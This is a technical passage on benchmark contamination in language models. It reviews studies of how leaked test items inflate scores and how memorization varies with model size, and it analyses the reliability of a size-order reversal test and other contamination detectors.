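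*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect of contamination grew with model size, in four OLMo-2 models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on leaked questions was about one percentage point higher after four repetitions and 19 points higher after 144.

#### Evidence from existing models

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) estimated the gain from contamination without training any models. It searched the training text of four Llama and three Pythia models for overlaps with 13 benchmarks, then subtracted each model's score on the items without substantial overlap from its score on the whole benchmark. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These estimates are correlational and would be too high if the overlapping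 items were also easier.

The largest Llama models gained more per contaminated item than the largest Pythia models on every benchmark but one. Within families, larger models clearly gained more in about half of the combinations of family and benchmark. On four benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, larger Llama models gained less than smaller ones, probably because the larger ones already did well without contamination.

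A stronger model can gain less from recall than a weaker one and still succeed more often, so a smaller gain does not imply a reversal. Suppose that two models each recall an answer with probability 0.5. If the weaker model would otherwise solve the item 40% of the time, recall raises its success rate by 30 points to 70%. If the stronger model would otherwise solve it 90% of the time, recall raises its success rate by only 5 points, to 95%.

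### Passages that only the smaller model memorized

Larger models memorize more overall, but they do not memorize everything that smaller ones do. Biderman and colleagues studied this overlap in the Pythia family because they wanted to use small models to predict what a large one would memorize. For each smaller model, they reported precision and recall. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized passages that the 12-billion-parameter model also memorized. Recall is the share of the 12-billion-parameter model's memorized passages that the smaller model also memorized. The last column of the table is calculated from these two figures.

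| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Passages only the smaller model memorized, per 100 memorized by the 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.9 |
| 160 million | 0.948 | 0.289 | 1.6 |
| 410 million | 0.940 | 0.401 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion | 0.931 | 0.512 | 3.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.926 | 0.554 | 4.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.909 | 0.658 | 6.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 | 10.4 |

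Suppose each passage behind these figures were a benchmark item that a model could answer only from memory. Between the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models, about 9% of the items that either model had memorized would be reversals. Between the 70-million and 12-billion models, fewer than 1% would be. In both comparisons, more than 90% of the memorized items would leave no reversal. Reversals would be most common between neighbouring models, whose order is the hardest to establish.

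Some passages that only a smaller model memorized may reflect an unstable measurement rather than a difference in size, because a model can gain or lose memorized passages during training. Biderman and colleagues tested seven saved versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model and found that the final version no longer reproduced 5.5% of the passages the sixth had memorized.

Exact reproduction of a 32-token continuation is also an imperfect test of whether a model has memorized a benchmark answer, which may be a single letter. A model could have memorized the letter without being able to reproduce the question. It could also reproduce the question but answer wrongly when the evaluator reorders the options.

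Exact continuation can miss memorization that other measures detect. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages four times, their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted those passages measurably better. But it got better at continuing them exactly only with 16 or more copies. So the Pythia figures show that models of different sizes can memorize different texts, but not how often only a small model would recall a benchmark answer.

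### Leaks that keep the answers in order

The order test also misses kinds of memorization other than recall that rises with model size. The table shows hypothetical answers from six models, ordered from weakest to strongest. Each row describes one item, first without a leak and then with one.

| What happens | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Every model can already solve the item | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
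| Every model recalls the answer | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Only the largest model recalls the answer | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| The models store the item but do not use it | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |

None of these rows contains an inverted pair. Recall barely raises the success rate on an easy item. If the weakest model solves the item 95% of the time without recall, and recalls the answer with probability 0.8, its success rate rises to 99%. With 20 answers per model, that adds less than one right answer on average.

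An item looks easy if every model recalls its answer. The questions that all four of Bordt and colleagues' models had seen 144 times looked easy in this way. An auditor might drop items that every model answers correctly because they provide no information about order, but this also removes the most thoroughly memorized items.

#### Contaminated items that models still get wrong

A model may have stored too little of an item to answer it. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to their uncontaminated models' error (loss) in predicting the MATH solutions, and estimated that scaling up training would never bring it below 3.594. Adding one copy of the test set to the training data brought almost all of their models below that limit. The exact limit is uncertain because it was extrapolated from five small models. Still, a single copy clearly lowered the models' error, while the share of problems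 they solved hardly changed until there were well over ten copies.

Long solutions are harder to recall than short ones because the model has more chances to leave the memorized path. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the loss on the t-th token of a solution as

E + A·t^(−α)

Here E is an error that stays constant throughout the solution, A is the size of an additional error at the start, and α determines how quickly the additional error shrinks. The chance of sampling a whole solution word for word is e^(−L), where L is the sum of these losses over all its tokens. If the loss is 0.01 on every token, the chance is 82% for a solution of 20 tokens but only 14% for one of 200. In heavily contaminated models, E is close to zero and the additional error shrinks so quickly that the chance levels off as solutions get longer. With less contamination, the same leak could lead a model to answer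 items with short solutions correctly but miss those with long ones.

The form of the leaked text can also matter. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two candidates fits a blank in a sentence. Wei and colleagues inserted some of these questions as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the multiple-choice items in the sentence format, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, and the models did worse on these items than on unseen ones. Models they trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals.

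The WinoGrande effect could even produce a reversal that points to the wrong model. If larger models memorize the leaked format more strongly, and this makes them more likely to fail in the other format, their success could fall with size. An auditor would then suspect the smaller models, although the larger ones had memorized more. This is a hypothesis, since it assumes that changing the format hurts larger models more.

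For the Pythia models, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* found many items in GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (a set of short programming problems) that overlapped with the training text, but no significant gain in scores. The overlaps may have been too slight to help, or the models may have been too weak to use what they had seen. Right and wrong answers alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

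### Items that only the largest model recalls

A new ability and a newly memorized answer can look the same in a response matrix. One GSM8K question asks how many wheels Henry has left from a box of 650 after he assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The 33B and 65B Llama models answered it correctly, but the 7B and 13B models did not. The closest match in the training text was a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles.

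*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, which reports this example, says the overlap probably helped the larger models. But larger models also solve more arithmetic problems they haven't seen. If the matching phrase came from another version of the problem, the stored answer would be wrong for 57 cars. New ability is at least as good an explanation, though the larger models may have learned a useful method from the similar text.

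An older method of finding memorized text treats a large model's advantage over a smaller one as a sign of memorization. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One way they chose suspicious passages was to compare the probabilities that the largest GPT-2 model and a smaller one assigned to each passage. The smaller model's probability indicates how predictable the text is. Both models should assign a high probability to a common phrase, but greater ability doesn't help a model predict a long serial number. If the large model assigns the number a high probability and the small one doesn't, the large model has probably memorized it.

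This reasoning does not apply to right and wrong answers, because a capable model can work out an answer it never saw. It works better for the wording of a question, because being able to solve the wheel problem does not help a model predict that the character's name is Henry or that the box holds 650 wheels.

Larger models predict most text somewhat better, so the auditor also needs new questions of the same type for comparison. Suppose a large model's average loss per token is 0.5 lower than a small model's on the new questions, but 2.0 lower on one benchmark question. The extra gap of 1.5 suggests that the large model memorized the question, but it doesn't show that the model memorized the answer.

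This method, too, can miss a question that both models memorized, because both then have a low loss and the gap between them may look normal. It also requires the probabilities that each model assigns to the text, which many commercial developers do not release.

### A direct test with published models

The controlled experiments mostly report averages over groups of items, which can't show whether a particular leaked item reversed between two sizes. A direct test requires knowing how often each item appeared in training and whether each model answered it correctly. Hubble comes closest to providing both. Its code repository, allegro-lab's *Hubble*, links to the models and the inserted questions and includes an evaluation command that saves the answer to every item. The repository also lists a folder of archived runs and results, but its documentation doesn't specify whether these include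 answers to individual items. Even if they don't, anyone with enough computing power can generate the answers from the released models without training anything.

An auditor would count inverted pairs between the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and calculate their share separately for items with 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies. Because Wei and colleagues assigned the copy counts at random, the items with zero copies are a fair comparison group. The standard versions of the models are another, because they were trained without the inserted items.

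An auditor could also use Hubble to imitate a leak that reached only the small model, by comparing the perturbed 1-billion model with the standard 8-billion model. The table shows what the two-route formula predicts if the models would solve an item with probabilities 0.40 and 0.60 without a leak, and recall it with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 after one. These four probabilities are invented, and the last column assumes that the two models succeed or fail independently.

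| Leak | 1-billion model's success | 8-billion model's success | Share of inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 | 16% |
| Reached both models | 0.58 | 0.88 | 7% |
| Reached only the 1-billion model | 0.58 | 0.60 | 23% |

With these invented numbers, if the leak reached both models, inverted pairs are less than half as common among leaked items as among clean ones, so finding one would be evidence against a leak. If only the small model saw the items, inverted pairs are about 1.5 times as common among leaked items, so finding one is still weak evidence that a particular item leaked. The real test would use measured numbers to determine how much an inverted pair should change an auditor's opinion in each situation.

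Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models with the text inserted during only one part of training. Models trained on the inserted text only in the first quarter had forgotten it by the end, while those trained on it only in the last quarter memorized more than usual. Another comparison, between one of the last-quarter models and the ordinary perturbed 8-billion-parameter model, would show whether the timing of a leak can produce reversals when both models were trained on the same items.

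The number of items limits how small an effect the test could detect. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 items with zero copies and 1,000 with one copy, but they typically inserted only about a tenth as many items 256 times each. With 100 items, a share of 16% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so the test would probably detect a fall to 7% but not a rise to 20%.

Hubble has only two model sizes, so trying the order test on a longer family requires other models. *Train Once, Answer All* has four sizes and releases its model checkpoints and its changes to the training data. The MATH models trained by Schaeffer and colleagues have five sizes and are also public. Those models have almost no mathematical ability, so nearly every right answer comes from recall, and an inverted pair would be fairly direct evidence that a smaller model recalled an answer that a larger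 one did not.

An auditor could also build artificial families from the MATH models, for example by combining a 93-million-parameter model trained on 316 copies with uncontaminated models of the other four sizes. Running the order test on every item would show what share of the leaked items it flags when only one model was trained on them. Repeating the test with models trained on the same number of copies at every size would show what share it misses when the whole family shares the leak. The auditor should keep the temperature below about 0.56, because the contaminated models' scores stayed stable in that range.

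The results would apply most directly to small base models that answer without extended reasoning. Current model families are much more capable and are trained further after pretraining, so their rates of inverted pairs could be quite different.

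## Checking whether a flagged item was memorized

Memorized items are probably rare, and reversals have many other causes, so most items that the order test flags may not be memorized. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, some model in the family has memorized 2% of them, and the order test flags 30% of the memorized items and 10% of the rest. The test would then flag 60 memorized items and 980 others.

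| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not memorized | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |

Only 60 of the 1,040 flagged items, about 6%, are memorized. The percentages in this example are invented, but modest changes to them would not make the method reliable. Even if the test flagged every memorized item, only 17% of flagged items would be memorized. For half of the flagged items to be memorized, the test would have to keep its 30% detection rate and flag only about 0.6% of the other items. In the Qwen3 family, the test flags between 8% and 56% of all items, depending on the benchmark.

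The 30% detection rate may also be too high. If most leaks reach every model in the family and leave the answers in order, the test might flag only 5% of memorized items. Then only 10 of 990 flagged items, or about 1%, would be memorized, so a flag would lower the probability that an item was memorized.

Counting flags across the benchmark doesn't reveal a small leak either. In the first example the overall flag rate is 10.4%, compared with 10% if nothing had leaked. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items m that an audit needs to detect a leak affecting a share α of the benchmark:

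m ≈ (2.49/(αe))²

The symbol e is the difference between a detector's average result on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its results on unseen items. The formula gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the leak, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For the order test in the example, e is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.30, or about 0.67, so the auditor would need about 35,000 items and a precise flag rate from clean items for comparison. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when it called for small samples, so it is only a rough guide. An audit that finds no evidence of a leak may have used too few items to detect one.

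### Controlling false discoveries

The order test applies its threshold to each item separately, so a large share of the flags on a benchmark can be false. In the Qwen3 family, the test flags 8.87% of GSM8K items. If 5% of all GSM8K items were flagged by chance, 56% of those flags would be false. The share would be 61% on MATH, 16% on MMLU and 9% on GPQA.

The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the N items from lowest to highest score, finds the last rank k at which the score is at most 0.05k/N, and flags every item up to that rank. On MMLU's 14,042 items, an item would need a score below 0.0000036 to be flagged alone. BSDProbe's 200,000 simulations cannot produce a score below about 0.000005, so an auditor would need more simulations to flag an isolated item. Several items with very low scores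 can still be flagged together.

In this procedure, a false discovery is a flag on an item whose true success rates are in order. A wrong answer key or a stable lucky guess can put the true rates out of order, so the procedure keeps those items flagged. On GPQA, where chance explains at most about 9% of flags, controlling false discoveries would leave most flags in place.

### Checks on the reversal itself

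Dates are the easiest thing to check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends recording the time between a benchmark's release and the end of a model's training data. A model whose training data ends before the benchmark's release cannot have memorized the answer key, although it may have seen the source of a question. If the small model has a later cutoff than the larger models in its family, unequal exposure is more plausible.

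The auditor should then sample new answers and fix the model order using other items, preferably from a separate benchmark. If the reversal disappears, chance or a doubtful ranking probably caused it. If it remains, the small model is more likely than the larger one to give the keyed answer, but the cause is still unknown. Suppose that half of the 980 false leads in the example were chance results. A second test at the same threshold would remove all but about 25 of those 490 items, but the other 490 would remain. Even if all 60 memorized items were flagged again, they would be only about 10% of the items left.

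Next, someone has to read the question, the answer key and the responses. If correcting the key or the scoring restores the expected order, the error can explain the flag without memorization. But if a model gives the same arbitrary wrong answer as the key, that can suggest it recalled the answer. Someone also has to check the grading program. Hu and colleagues' program took the last capital letter in a response when it could not find an option letter in the usual ways. For short answers, it also accepted partial text matches, so a response that named several candidates could get credit for one of them.

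The auditor should also test a second model family, because a reversal that appears in unrelated families is less likely to come from isolated recall. If it appears in only one family, memorization could explain it, but so could stable guesses or differences between training runs. The families must be independent of each other. The mixed set that Hu and colleagues tested includes a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, so that set is not fully independent of the Qwen families.

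### New versions of the question

If a model recognizes a question by its wording, changing the wording should reduce its success rate. The auditor can write several paraphrases and compare how much the success rate drops for the small model and for larger models in the same family. In the two-route example, model 3's success rate would fall from 0.84 to 0.20 if the paraphrases prevented recall completely, while the rates of models that had not memorized the answer would stay about the same.

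The comparison with other models is necessary because a paraphrase can also be easier or harder than the original. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on versions reworded by GPT-4o. With the new wording, changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 8.9 percentage points to a loss of 13.6. GPT-4o gained the most, perhaps because it had written the new wording. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, so low for a strong model that its answers may not have been extracted properly. The results are too noisy to show how much memorization contributed.

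If the small model still succeeds on the paraphrases, it does not depend on the exact wording, but it may be recognizing the question and recalling a memorized answer.

A version with a different correct answer, like the altered stapling problem, can provide more specific evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit of Kimi K3.1 in which Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker used this approach. They edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden-test rules that the model had stated, and the model kept following the old rule. This result is much easier to interpret than an ordinary drop in accuracy.

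Fresh questions can separate recall from real skill, as they can on tasks with inverse scaling. If the small model fails on new questions of the same type and difficulty, memorization of the original becomes more plausible. So does a lucky guess that the model repeats every time, because guessing one answer correctly doesn't help it answer other questions.

Such questions are hard to write. Braun notes that most benchmarks have no exchangeable twin, meaning an unseen set of comparable questions. An auditor would therefore have to write several new questions for each flagged item and check that they are as difficult as the original, for example by testing them on models trained before the benchmark was published. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty could look like memorization.

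### Recall of the question's text

A leak may also show up when a model writes out the test item. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported that some base models did this in a continuation test. The items counted as matches did not appear in the prompts.

An item counted as a match only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases or equivalent programs. The table shows the percentage of items that matched on seven of the 20 benchmarks.

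| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

ERNIE reproduced a far larger share of the items in OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), GSM8K and GPQA than the other models did. On HumanEval, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 also reproduced most items, while the DeepSeek model and Tencent's Hy3-preview reproduced fewer than a tenth.

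#### Why a match is strong evidence

Exact reproduction is strong evidence of memorization because a model is very unlikely to produce a long text word for word by chance. A model that was not trained on an item but predicted each token with probability 0.8 would reproduce 100 tokens exactly about twice in ten billion attempts. ERNIE and MiMo even reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from a HumanEval problem. ERNIE also produced several items in the same order as the test set, which suggests that its training data included the benchmark file itself.

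WinoGrande is an exception, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not treat matches on it as evidence of a leak. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one can construct the other. All four models had similar match rates on it.

A match also does not show that the model needed to have memorized the question to answer it. ERNIE scored 91.21% on GSM8K, or 17.21% if every item it reproduced is marked wrong. But the other three models scored between 72% and 85% while reproducing at most 5.1% of the items, so ERNIE could probably have solved many of the items it reproduced without having memorized them.

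For a flagged item, the auditor should run the same test on every model size in the family. If only the small model reproduces the question and its answer, that supports the view that the small model recalls the item better than the larger ones do. If the larger models reproduce them too, the item did leak, but the leak does not by itself explain why the small model did better on it. The four models in the study came from different developers, so its results do not show how often either case occurs.

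#### Why no match is weak evidence

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* that a model usually needs repeated exposure to a text to recall it exactly, so it may have memorized an answer without being able to write out the whole question.

The test can also miss memorized items. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with more tests, but its reference programs can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% along with the HumanEval+ reference program. Someone who saw only the 6.1% could wrongly conclude that few of these questions had leaked. On MMLU, the researchers limited each output to 256 tokens, which leaves room for only a few more questions.

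Other recall tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to the text. These tests can detect familiarity even when the model does not reproduce the text exactly, but *EvalSafetyGap* reports that they are less reliable when the training data contained a paraphrase of the question.

### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, an auditor can search it for the item, using tools such as Data Portraits and the ROOTS Search Tool for very large collections of text. If the search finds the question and answer, the model was exposed to them, and the number of copies indicates how well it might recall them. But finding them does not explain a reversal if every model in the family trained on that data.

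A search that finds nothing is less informative, because it may miss a translation, a paraphrase or text that the developer added during later training. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024, none had disclosed its full training data, so a complete search was impossible.

Searching the web is a poor substitute for searching the training data, since a page may be online without being in that data. Reddy and Karmakar found substantial parts of the question together with the correct answer in web results for 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. They also asked six models to restore a hidden wrong option or a missing word in the same questions, which flagged 72.5% of the questions on average. This second figure probably overestimates memorization, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

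### How reliable other detectors are

Methods designed to detect contamination also make many mistakes. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models for which they knew whether the data had been used in training. Only 201 of 335 evaluations (60%) were correct.

Each method had a different weakness:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspected dataset with similar data that the model has not seen. It wrongly reported that three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training sections of MMLU and DROP, a reading test. Differences between those sections and the test sections used for comparison may have caused the errors.
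- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text. With only 2,000 documents per dataset, that text was too unlike the original, and 12 of 32 results were correct. With nearly all the available data, 23 were correct.
- CoDeC measures whether examples from a dataset reduce the model's confidence on other examples from it. It gave nearly the same scores to sections that the models had trained on and sections that they had not.

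All three methods judge whole datasets, so even a correct result would not show that a model memorized one flagged item.

Later training can make contamination harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after contamination weakened the evidence that detectors use but left the scores inflated.

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on individual items in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*. For each model, they chose 600 questions it had answered incorrectly, trained it on 300 of them for ten passes, and tried to identify those 300. One method checked whether the model could write out the answer options. Another checked whether the model gave the highest probability to the options in their original order.

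On MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, these methods had F1 scores of about 84%. F1 combines the share of leaked items a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Half of the items had leaked, so a detector that flagged everything would score 67%. One that flagged 90% of leaked items and 30% of the others would score 82%. On a benchmark where 2% of items had leaked, only about 6% of that detector's flags would be correct, the same share as for the order test in the opening example.

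#### Agreement between detectors

Combining detectors does not necessarily solve the problem. When Hidayat and colleagues flagged every item that either method flagged, they found more leaked items but also raised more false alarms, and F1 fell to 82%.

Requiring more than one detector to flag an item would reduce false alarms, but how much depends on whether the detectors make independent mistakes. Suppose each detector is three times as likely to flag a memorized item as any other item. If their errors are independent, flags from two detectors raise the probability that the item was memorized from 2% to about 16%, and flags from three raise it to about 36%. If the same predictable wording misleads all three, the second and third flags add little evidence.

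Agreement on broad patterns is even weaker evidence. Reddy and Karmakar found the most contamination in science and mathematics subjects with both their web search and recall tests, and they call this agreement convergent evidence. But they compared only four categories, so two unrelated rankings would agree on the top category a quarter of the time.

### The missing validation

No known study has tested size-order reversals against items known to have leaked, so the true values of the 30% and 10% in the opening example are unknown.

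Researchers could measure them by adapting the experiment by Hidayat and colleagues or existing models trained on deliberately inserted test questions. A researcher could train only the smallest model in a family on 300 randomly chosen items, leave another 300 out, and run the order test on all 600. Random selection would avoid favouring questions the model could not already answer, where a leak has the largest effect. The researcher should also leak the items to every size, as with the published models, and use far fewer than ten passes in some runs to imitate an accidental leak.
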